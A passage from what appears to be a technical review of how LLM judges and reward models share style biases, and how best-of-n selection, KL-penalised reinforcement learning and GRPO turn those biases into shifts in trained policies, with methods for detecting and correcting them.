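This is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. It equals n when the errors are uncorrelated, and otherwise approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows. In the worked calculation, the errors of scorers with the same style preference correlate at 2/3, so any number of them counts as at most 1.5 independent scorers.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) calculated it for several panels that judged response pairs from RewardBench. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated it for a labelling task, and *SynthAVE* (2026) calculated it for 21 combinations of judge model and prompt that checked product data.

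| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| These three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| These six and five open-weight judges | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

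GPT, Claude and Grok were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors overlapped far more than those of the weaker open-weight models. Errors were about as correlated between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as among the Gemini models (0.40), but much less correlated between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge (0.07). In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, judges from the same model family had more similar errors (0.53) than judges from different families (0.34).

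Some of the overlap could come from hard questions, which every judge is more likely to get wrong. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by how the open-weight judges did on each pair, the correlation among frontier judges on RewardBench barely changed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The judges answered "contradiction" in 51% of these mistakes, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. None of these studies isolates style, but a shared preference for headings would affect a panel in the same way as this shared preference for one label.

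A larger effective number doesn't guarantee better decisions. The majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was correct on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for the panel of eleven, because the three are individually more accurate. A low correlation between judges can also be misleading. Some judges are prone to position bias, a preference for whichever response is in a certain position. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where these judges already supported the response originally labeled worse. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, majority decisions became less reliable, but the measured correlation between judges fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared more independent.

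### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, usually by averaging them. Some versions also subtract a penalty when the models disagree, since disagreement suggests that at least one of them is wrong. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early and thorough test of ensembles at Google in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then turned each copy into five reward models, using the same preference data but different seeds.

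Although the reward models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs, two from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. Ensembles benefited from this variety. In best-of-n selection of summaries, the average single reward model at the largest size chose a summary that beat an unselected one 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models with the same pretraining reached 87.3%, and one of five with different pretraining reached 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors.

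Reinforcement learning exposed preferences that every member of the ensemble shared. About 8% of the responses in the preference data for a chat assistant were lists, and the share was almost the same among preferred and rejected responses. After training on the ensemble's average score, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Averaging did not prevent these shifts, which also occurred with individual reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the policy towards kinds of responses that were rare in the preference data and on which all the reward models made the same kind of error.

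Later work has mostly tried to make ensembles more efficient or more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs in which several small scoring layers share one network, and others that average the weights of separately trained reward models. It also cites a comparison in which small trainable additions throughout the network (LoRA) worked better than separate scoring layers alone. But ensemble members that learn from the same preference data can all learn the same style preference.

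Even reward models trained on the same data can score the same response very differently. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, scored the same responses with ten reward models trained on about 50,000 preference pairs. The variance of the ten scores for a response ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of over two points. The score gap between the chosen and rejected responses also varied across models, so prompt offsets don't explain the disagreement.

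The ten scorers were less separate than this suggests. The researchers trained one reward model built on Gemma-2B, froze its network, attached nine more scoring layers, and trained only the ten layers. Each layer has 2,048 weights. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 2,060 training steps, the optimiser could move each weight by at most about 0.02, which is about the size of common random starting values for such a layer. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the starting values. However, ten fully separate networks could have differed in more ways.

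Variance among scorers measures only what they don't share. In the worked calculation, the scores that several scorers give one answer have an expected variance of 1, whether the variance of their shared style preference is 0, 2 or 200. Penalizing disagreement would therefore not reduce that preference.

### Looking for disagreements

Disagreements are still useful, because at most one side of each can be right. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for the response pairs on which two reward models disagree most and have an adjudicator decide them. They first rescale each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset. For reward models a and b and two responses to a prompt x, the discrepancy is

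|[a(x,y₁) − a(x,y₂)] − [b(x,y₁) − b(x,y₂)]|

A prompt offset cancels within each bracket, but it can still affect the result through the rescaling. In the worked example with writers A, B and C, the first scorer's scores run from 2 to 8, so A's two-point lead over C becomes 0.33. Adding ten points to prompt 3 widens the range to 2 to 18, and the same lead shrinks to 0.125. The competition would then choose pairs mainly by the other reward model's scores.

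The researchers had language models from a pool of 20 write five responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They compared ten reward models in all 45 pairings and selected the ten largest discrepancies for each pairing. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better response in each of the 450 selected response pairs. Judging every pair of responses to the same prompt would have taken 10,000 comparisons.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the adjudicator most often, on 91.6% of its contested pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, although it had the highest average on RewardBench 2 among the scorers compared earlier. The old DeBERTa model agreed on 36.7%.

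These rates compare each reward model with the other nine, so they can't be read as ordinary accuracies. When two reward models prefer different responses, the adjudicator must agree with exactly one of them, so the ten rates should average about 50%, and they average 49.9%. A rate of 24.9% therefore means that when the model disagreed most strongly with the other nine, the adjudicator usually agreed with the other model. It does not mean that the model is wrong on three out of four pairs overall.

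Style may have decided many of these contests. In one example, a Skywork model preferred the shorter of two answers about a lemming jumping off a cliff, while the adjudicator preferred the more comprehensive one. Luo and colleagues count this as length bias, but both answers explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth and trace it to the same Disney film. If the adjudicator favours detail for its own sake, a reward model that penalises padding will lose however well it judges content.

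Luo and colleagues list the possible style preferences of their adjudicator, Claude, as a limitation. They also had three language-processing researchers judge 200 of the pairs, and the majority agreed with Claude on 94.5%. Two other LLM judges agreed with Claude on 95% and 96%. The human check is stronger evidence because the LLM judges may share a bias. It supports the ranking under the user standard if the intended users resemble the three researchers. An auditor who wants to measure correctness still can't tell whether the researchers and the LLM judges all preferred the more detailed answer.

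The competition also can't detect a bias that all its reward models share equally. Subtracting one scorer's lead from another's cancels anything that raises both leads by the same amount, whether that is a shared bias or real quality. If all ten reward models overvalued bullet points by the same amount, bullet points would add nothing to any discrepancy.

### A design that separates shared bias from shared judgement

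Agreement between scorers is informative only if the scorers have different training data and base models, the answers deliberately vary in style, and the quality label comes from none of the scorers. The styles must vary because a style bias can't show up in answers that share one style. If every answer in the worked calculation had the same style, the two biased scorers would correlate with quality at 0.71 instead of 0.50, and their bias would go unnoticed until a policy began to write in a different style.

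For each prompt, the auditor could take one correct and one incorrect answer to a maths problem and rewrite both as a short paragraph, a long paragraph and a list. Checking the final answer and each step provides the label. The auditor then calculates, within prompts, the correlation ρ between two scorers and each scorer's correlation with the label, v₁ and v₂. The agreement left after accounting for quality is

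remaining correlation = (ρ − v₁v₂) / √((1 − v₁²)(1 − v₂²))

For the two scorers with the same style preference, the correlation that remains after removing quality is (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.67. For the two with no style preference it is zero, because quality explains all their agreement. The next step is to remove the average effect of each style from the scores as well. If the remaining correlation then drops from 0.67 to about zero, the styles in the test explain the shared bias.

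Noisy labels can make scorers appear to share a bias. Suppose the label is one person's rating, and half its variance is noise. The two scorers without a style preference would then each correlate with the label at 0.5 instead of 0.71, and the formula would give a remaining correlation of 0.33. Labels based on verified answers avoid this problem, and averaging several ratings reduces it.

Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose between ways of combining judges' votes. That is enough to detect a large overlap in errors, but a correlation estimated at 0.2 from 100 items has a margin of error of about 0.2. Accurate scorers need more items because they make few errors to compare. A scorer with 92% accuracy would make only about eight errors on 100 pairs.

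The auditor should also choose scorers by their measured error correlations, because brand and base model don't reliably show which scorers make similar errors. If a substantial correlation remains after removing the effects of quality and all the tested styles, the scorers share some other preference. The best place to look for it is the incorrect answers that they all scored highly.

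## Working out what a style preference does to training

The effect of a style preference on a trained model depends on which score differences the training uses. A preference for lists can create score differences among responses to the same prompt, and also between prompts if some get more lists than others. Best-of-n selection and group-based reinforcement learning use only the differences within a prompt, while filtering across prompts also uses the differences between prompts.

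The table lists four uses. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the model it started as. GRPO is a training method that compares each response with others to the same prompt.

| Use of the scores | Effect of a prompt offset | Effect of differences within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | None | Only their order matters |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | None on the best policy | Their size matters, relative to the penalty |
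| GRPO | None | Their size matters, relative to the spread of the group |
| Filtering across prompts | Changes which prompts supply the data | Changes which responses to each prompt stay in |

Suppose a developer has 100 recipe answers and 100 condolence letters, all equally good. Lists appear in 80 of the recipe answers and 20 of the letters, and the reward model adds one point for a list. If the developer keeps the top-scoring half, only the 100 answers with lists remain. The share of answers with lists rises from 50% to 100%, and the share of recipes from 50% to 80%. Best-of-n selection would also favour lists, but it keeps one answer to every prompt, so the mix of topics would stay the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that subtracting each prompt's mean score usually made the selected responses worse, so it is not a safe general remedy.

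### Choosing among responses to one prompt

A scorer can agree well with quality labels across a whole dataset and still be poor at best-of-n selection. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the gap on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four responses: two from Llama-3.3-70B under the same instructions, one from that model under different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the data. The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge's choices capture:

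recovery = (quality of judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of best choices − quality of random choices)

Across all responses, the judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27, and recovery was 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from a random pick.

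The overall correlation is higher because 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores came from differences between prompts. By the formula for pooled correlations given earlier, only about 0.06 of the 0.47 comes from agreement within prompts. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts have good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

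Ties made the choice even harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt had equal scores, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score, and one of them was chosen at random. In Landesberg's example, four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the expected quality of the selected response is about 0.74.

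The judge could detect some differences between responses that it had scored equally. When GPT-5 compared responses directly on 7,000 pairs instead of scoring them separately, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. These figures include 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful response, which raise the recovery. But direct comparison was also 78.5% accurate on the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores had tied and the reference had not. When judges had to compare all the pairs among four responses within a fixed amount of text, however, direct comparison did worse than separate scores for GPT-4.1-mini and, in a small trial, for GPT-5.

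Style can decide which response is chosen when a scorer detects no difference in quality. Landesberg recalibrated the scores of several judges with response length as an extra input. Recovery rose by 2.6 percentage points on average because length broke ties, but agreement with the reference about which response in a pair was better fell by 3.7 points. A reward model's scores rarely tie exactly, but even a small style preference decides near-ties. If 20% of equally good responses have the favoured style, a bonus of only 0.01 points makes best-of-4 selection return that style 59% of the time and best-of-16 selection 97% of the time.

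The choice of test responses affects how good a judge looks. Including the deliberately unhelpful response for each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the good responses. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, all five judges tested had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. GPT-5.2 did best, with correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts and a recovery of 69.4%. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B were 0.31, 0.23 and 18.6%. Landesberg estimates that best-of-4 selection needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4 to capture half the possible gain.

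A pilot with 24 prompts came closest to ordinary best-of-n selection, because one model wrote all the responses to each prompt. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was 2.2%. The sample is too small to rely on, but the result is still a warning for reinforcement learning, where one policy also writes all the responses. Landesberg didn't train any models on the scores, so the study is evidence about selection only.

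### How far a bonus can move a trained policy

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for departing from the reference model, which is the policy as it was before training:

average of r(x,y) − β × KL(policy, reference)

The KL divergence measures how different the two models' probabilities are, and β sets how heavily the difference counts. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the policy that maximises this objective:

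policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Adding the same offset to every score for a prompt multiplies the exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, so the offset cancels and only the score differences between responses matter. If response a scores one point higher than response b, training multiplies the odds of a against b by exp(1/β).

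With a style bonus of 1 and a β of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the style by e², or about 7.4. If the reference model uses the style in 20% of its answers, the odds start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. They rise to 1.85, so the trained policy uses the style in about 65% of its answers. This assumes that answers with and without the style are equally good. The table gives the results for other starting rates and bonuses, with the same β.

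| Share of answers with the style before training | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% | 5.3% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 23.4% | 40.5% | 64.9% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |

The scale of the scores matters here, unlike in best-of-n selection. Multiplying every score by three has the same effect as dividing β by three. In the example, the style's share would rise to 99% instead of 65%, even though every pair of responses is still ranked the same way. Two reward models with identical accuracy can therefore lead to different policies.

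Many training runs use a much smaller β than 0.5. *Reward Bias Substitution*, for instance, used 0.02 when it tested a length penalty. At that value, a bonus of 0.1 would raise a style's frequency from 20% to 97%. Developers normally stop training long before the policy reaches the optimum, so the formula gives the direction and limit of the change but doesn't predict the result of a particular run.

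For small bonuses there is a simple approximation:

change in the style's share ≈ within-prompt covariance of style and score / β

Like correlation, covariance measures how two quantities vary together, but it also depends on how much each one varies. For a style used in 20% of answers with a bonus of 0.1, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016. Dividing by 0.5 gives a predicted rise of 3.2 percentage points, close to the exact 3.4. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses a covariance as one of its predictors of how trained policies will use headers, bold text and list markers.

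A covariance computed from ordinary responses also reflects any differences in quality that are correlated with the style. To estimate the part that comes from bias, the auditor can replace the bonus in the formula with the score difference between matched rewrites.

### How GRPO enlarges small gaps

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is a widely used method for training language models. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

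advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Because the advantage calculation divides by the spread of the group's scores, nearly equal scores can produce advantages as large as very different scores do.

| Scores in the group | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
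| 5.1, 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 | 0.05 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 6.0, 6.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 7.0, 5.1, 5.0, 3.0 | 1.41 | +1.40, +0.05, −0.02, −1.43 |

If the four answers in the top row are equally good and the 0.1-point gap comes from a preference for headings, that preference is the whole training signal for that prompt. In the bottom row, the same gap between 5.1 and 5.0 counts for only 0.07, because the answers in that group differ widely in quality. A small style preference therefore has the most influence on prompts where the policy's answers are about equally good.

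Style can determine the advantages even when the between-prompt share is high. Suppose a second prompt has scores of 15.1, 15.1, 15.0 and 15.0. The share for the two prompts is then above 0.999, but style still determines all eight advantages.

Training can reinforce rare styles especially strongly. If one response in a group of 16 has a favoured phrase and the responses are otherwise equally good, that response gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. The size of the bonus for the phrase doesn't affect these values, as long as it is much larger than the small constant that developers add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If the phrase appears in 1% of responses, about 15% of groups of 16 will contain it.

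In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat each score as quality plus noise. When the responses to a prompt differ little in quality, dividing by the standard deviation mostly enlarges the noise. A style preference does more lasting damage than noise of the same size, because it pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

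The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts with the reward model Athene-RM-8B, once with standard GRPO and once without dividing by the standard deviation. GPT-4o then compared each policy's responses with those of a baseline model. Dropping the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative writing prompts, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The change made little difference in maths, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The experiment supports the noise explanation but doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from giving style less weight.

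The failure can be worse with a noisier reward. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) reports groups of responses that deserved identical rewards but got different ones by chance, with a variance of about 0.00001. GRPO rescaled that variance to 1, so the advantages were random and training failed. The researchers still subtracted the group mean but stopped dividing by the standard deviation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error in GRPO's updates that is proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance, so if the noise stays the same, the limit rises as the reward variance falls.

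*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division. It argues that low reward variance on a prompt indicates that the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy, changes slowly there, so a larger step is safe. Under its assumptions, GRPO converges faster with the division than an otherwise similar method without it. This is compatible with the objections, because faster convergence only means reaching high scores sooner, which is good if the small differences between scores reflect quality and bad if they reflect style.

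### Why a reward model still needs variance within prompts

A developer worried about style might look for a reward model that gives nearly equal scores to all responses to a prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this can make learning very slow. They consider training with a KL penalty and prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

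V^(−1/3)

where V is the average within-prompt variance of the scores for the initial policy's responses. Cutting V to a thousandth multiplies this lower bound on training time by ten. If all the likely responses score about the same, making one of them more probable barely changes the average score, so the gradient is small.

The researchers tested the theory with Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained five other reward models to predict its preferences. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from Pythia. A sixth reward model ranked all responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them closer scores. The table shows three of the five trained models, the sixth model, and ArmoRM, all rescaled to a common range.

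| Reward model | Variance within prompts | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on Pythia's responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on none of Pythia's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

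Training with the compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models that separated the responses more. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance but −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. An average of the two had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. In longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models than with ArmoRM, and it could decline.

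Higher reward variance helps training only if it comes from differences in quality. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy. The scores it gave rose the most during training, but the true reward did not rise more than it did with the other reward models, because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate. A style bonus of b points adds b² × p × (1 − p) to the within-prompt variance, where p is the share of responses with the style. A one-point bonus for a style used in 20% of responses adds 0.16. A reward model with this bonus would look better for training if judged by variance alone, but the extra variance only speeds up learning of the style.

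ArmoRM is also an imperfect standard of quality. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it preferred the version with bold text 98% of the time, so some of the gains in "true" reward may come from more bold text. Razin and colleagues found similar results with a different reward model as the standard, though that model could have its own style preferences.

GRPO changes this trade-off because it divides by the group standard deviation. If a reward model compresses all its scores by the same factor, this division restores the original advantages and prevents the slowdown. But it enlarges style differences by the same factor as quality differences. A developer using GRPO therefore needs to know how much of the within-prompt variance comes from style and how much from quality.

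That mix depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. A bonus for lists adds almost no variance if the policy uses lists in 1% or 99% of its answers, and the most at 50%. An audit of other models' responses can therefore miss a preference that matters for this policy, or find one that doesn't. The auditor should score responses from the policy itself, and repeat this during training as its style changes.

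### Which score shifts GRPO ignores and which it learns

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) distinguished shifts in scores that affect GRPO training from shifts that don't. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe someone as black or white, or as female or male, and kept pairs where the difference shouldn't affect the answer. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored each response under both versions of its prompt. The comparison includes only responses without words that would need changing, such as "she", so both scores are for the same text.

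The table shows how much higher the score was under the white or male version.

| Difference in the prompt | All responses | Responses written for the white or male version | Responses written for the black or female version | Half the gap between the two groups of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White minus black | +0.243 | +0.331 | +0.153 | 0.09 |
| Male minus female | +0.236 | +0.379 | +0.088 | 0.15 |

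The average shift of about 0.24 works like a prompt offset. It raises the scores of all responses to the white or male version of a prompt equally, so it also raises the group mean, and GRPO removes the shift by subtracting that mean. Filtering across prompts would not remove it, so responses to the white or male versions would pass a fixed cut-off more often.

The remaining 0.09 or 0.15 is a bonus that a response gets under the prompt it was written for. This bonus raises the scores of some responses relative to others in the same group, so GRPO trains the policy to tailor its answers to a characteristic that should make no difference.

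Training had the expected effect. The researchers started from a Qwen3-4B model that they had fine-tuned on prompts without demographic information. They used the reward model to score responses written for both versions of a prompt under just one version, swapping words such as "he" and "she" where necessary. Before GRPO, the two sets of responses had nearly the same distribution of scores. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the responses written for that version scored higher than those written for the other. Three LLM judges also gave the trained policy lower ratings on all four criteria, which included keeping the tone consistent and not assuming a different level of ability.

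This study is about demographic differences, but the distinction applies to any style. An extra point for every answer about cooking does not affect GRPO, but an extra point for only the warm ones teaches the policy to be warm when it discusses cooking.

A difference in scores between prompts can also become a preference between responses to the same prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider preference data in which requests for academic papers have only papers as responses and requests for briefs have only briefs. Bradley-Terry training compares papers with papers and briefs with briefs, so it doesn't determine how the two formats score relative to each other. The reward model takes the prompt and response together as input, and it can associate higher scores with the format of a paper instead of with the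 request for one. This doesn't affect the training comparisons, because both responses in a pair have the same format. But once the policy answers a request for a brief with something that reads like a paper, that response gets an advantage over a proper brief.

In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a catchy advertising phrase about healthy eating. The reward model gave a technology article a score of −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15, so best-of-n selection between the two would return the article. In a GRPO group containing only these two responses, the article would get an advantage of +1 and the advertisement −1. The article may have scored higher for another reason, such as its detail. Still, the mechanism means an auditor can't dismiss a preference just because it appears mainly between prompts. A useful test is to answer the same request in several formats, including unsuitable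 ones, and check whether the suitable one scores highest.

### Style drift in trained policies

A change of style after training does not by itself show that a scorer caused it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examines training that rewards only a correct final answer. The reasoning before the answer can drift away from ordinary language even though its style is not scored. In one example, a small Llama model trained on grade-school maths problems confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

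*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that summaries lose emotional language after RLHF, and attributes about 82% of the downward pressure on emotional words to the KL penalty rather than the reward model. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the optimum, in which the penalty only pulls the policy back towards the reference model. If every response received the same reward, the best policy would be the reference model itself, with its original tone. The attribution may accurately describe the pressures during training, but establishing the cause would require training the same model with a different penalty and, separately, with a different reward model.

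A loss of variety is also different from a change in style. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with standard GRPO, the average number of answers with distinct meanings on a test of variety fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while a measure of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. The model's answers had become more alike in content, but counting repeated phrases would have revealed little of the change.

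The spread of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' policies is stronger evidence, because the researchers knew how rare lists had been in the preference data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) goes further and traces a habit in released models to a particular reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more often. Much of the increase came from responses to users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

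OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that answered the same problem with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The comparison is within-prompt, as it should be, but outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Scoring matched rewrites with only the creature removed would better test whether the word itself raised the score. OpenAI doesn't report how large the score differences were.

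The habit also spread to prompts where this reward did not apply. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them. The formula for the optimum can't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately, whereas a real policy uses the same network for every prompt. An auditor tracking drift should therefore include prompts from outside the part of training that used the scorer.

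Training a model on an earlier model's outputs can pass on the earlier model's style. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the habit. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

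## Correcting a style preference and checking the result

A developer who finds an unwanted style preference in a reward model can retrain the model, adjust its scores afterwards, or edit the part of the network that produces the scores. Any of these can remove the preference on test data. It is harder to tell whether a policy trained on the corrected scores writes better answers, because the policy may exploit another preference instead.

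### Retraining the reward model

Early corrections changed the reward model's training. ODIN, a 2024 method that *BiasReducer* lists as a training-based correction, gives the reward model two output heads. Each head is a final layer that turns the network's internal state into a number. During training, the sum of the two numbers predicts the annotators' choices. The loss pushes one head's output to correlate with response length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length head and uses the other head's output as the reward.

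The length head can capture some quality along with length. If complete answers are usually longer, part of the reward for completeness goes to the length head, which the developer discards. The developer also has to specify the style before training and retrain the model to remove a different one.

RRM, from 2025, changes the training data instead. As *Reward Bias Substitution* describes it, RRM pairs each prompt with responses to other prompts and labels those responses as the losers. Some of the losers are then long and tidy, so length and tidiness predict the winner less well. *BiasReducer* tests an RRM-based procedure on five reward models. Their average accuracy on the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has more detail or formatting, rose from 52.5% to 56.7%.

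### Fitting and subtracting the effect of length

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model. The method treats each score as an unbiased score plus a bias that depends only on length. It estimates the bias at each length by a regression that gives most weight to responses of similar length, and then subtracts it:

corrected score = r(x,y) − estimated bias at the length of y

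Suppose 200-word responses average 2.0 points and 400-word responses average 3.0. The correction subtracts one more point from the longer responses than from the shorter ones. If 0.6 points of that difference are deserved because the longer responses are more complete, the correction removes those 0.6 points too.

This correction raised FsfairX's accuracy by 30 points on Hard comparisons and lowered it by 29 on Easy ones. It can also fail in best-of-n selection, because the regression pools responses to different prompts. Fein and colleagues applied it to the AllenAI reward model and used the corrected scores to choose among 64 solutions to each of 807 grade-school maths problems. The correlation between length and score within a problem rose from 0.03 to 0.15, and the share of selected solutions that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. This is probably because harder problems need longer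 solutions and get lower scores, so scores fall with length in the pooled data. Removing that trend then adds points to the longer solutions to every problem.

### Projecting a style out of the activations

Fein and colleagues' own correction works on the reward model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. They first collect pairs of texts that differ mainly in one style, such as short and long correct solutions to the same problem. For each text, they record the activations at its last token, just before the final layer. The average for the long solutions minus the average for the short ones gives a direction, which they scale to length one and call p. For a new response with activations h, the correction is

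h′ = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far the response lies along the style direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. For example, if h is (3, 4), p is (1, 0) and α is 1, then h′ is (0, 4). A final layer with weights (0.5, 1) now gives the response 4 points instead of 5.5. To remove several styles, the researchers make the directions perpendicular to each other and subtract the response's component along each one.

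The table shows how removing the length direction changed the results of the padding experiment, in which each reward model compared a correct solution with an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct solution | Accuracy, long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
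| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The average absolute gap between the two columns shrank from 18.5 to 3.8 points. DeBERTa lost its apparent accuracy on long solutions, as it should have, because that accuracy came from a preference for long text.

A similar correction for hedging reduced the average penalty for a hedged correct answer from 22.6 points to about zero, but it overcorrected in some cases. On knowledge questions that the smallest Skywork model had ranked correctly, the model almost never scored the hedged correct answer above the direct one before the correction. Afterwards it did so about 37% of the time, even though the researchers wanted the direct answer to score higher.

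Removing the length direction lowered mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this non-inferior because the loss is reliably smaller than five points. That margin is generous, since about five points separate the first- and fifth-ranked reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points for DeBERTa, 1.9 for the AllenAI model and at most 0.8 for the Skywork models.

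Correcting a style preference can change the scale of the scores even if accuracy stays the same. Removing the hedging direction raised the accuracy of the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B from 85.4% to 86.0%, but it reduced the average score advantage of chosen over rejected responses from 10.7 to 7.6 points. In training with a KL penalty, shrinking every score difference by that factor would have the same effect as raising the penalty coefficient β by about 40%. A policy trained on the corrected scores could therefore change less than one trained on the original scores, for a reason unrelated to hedging.

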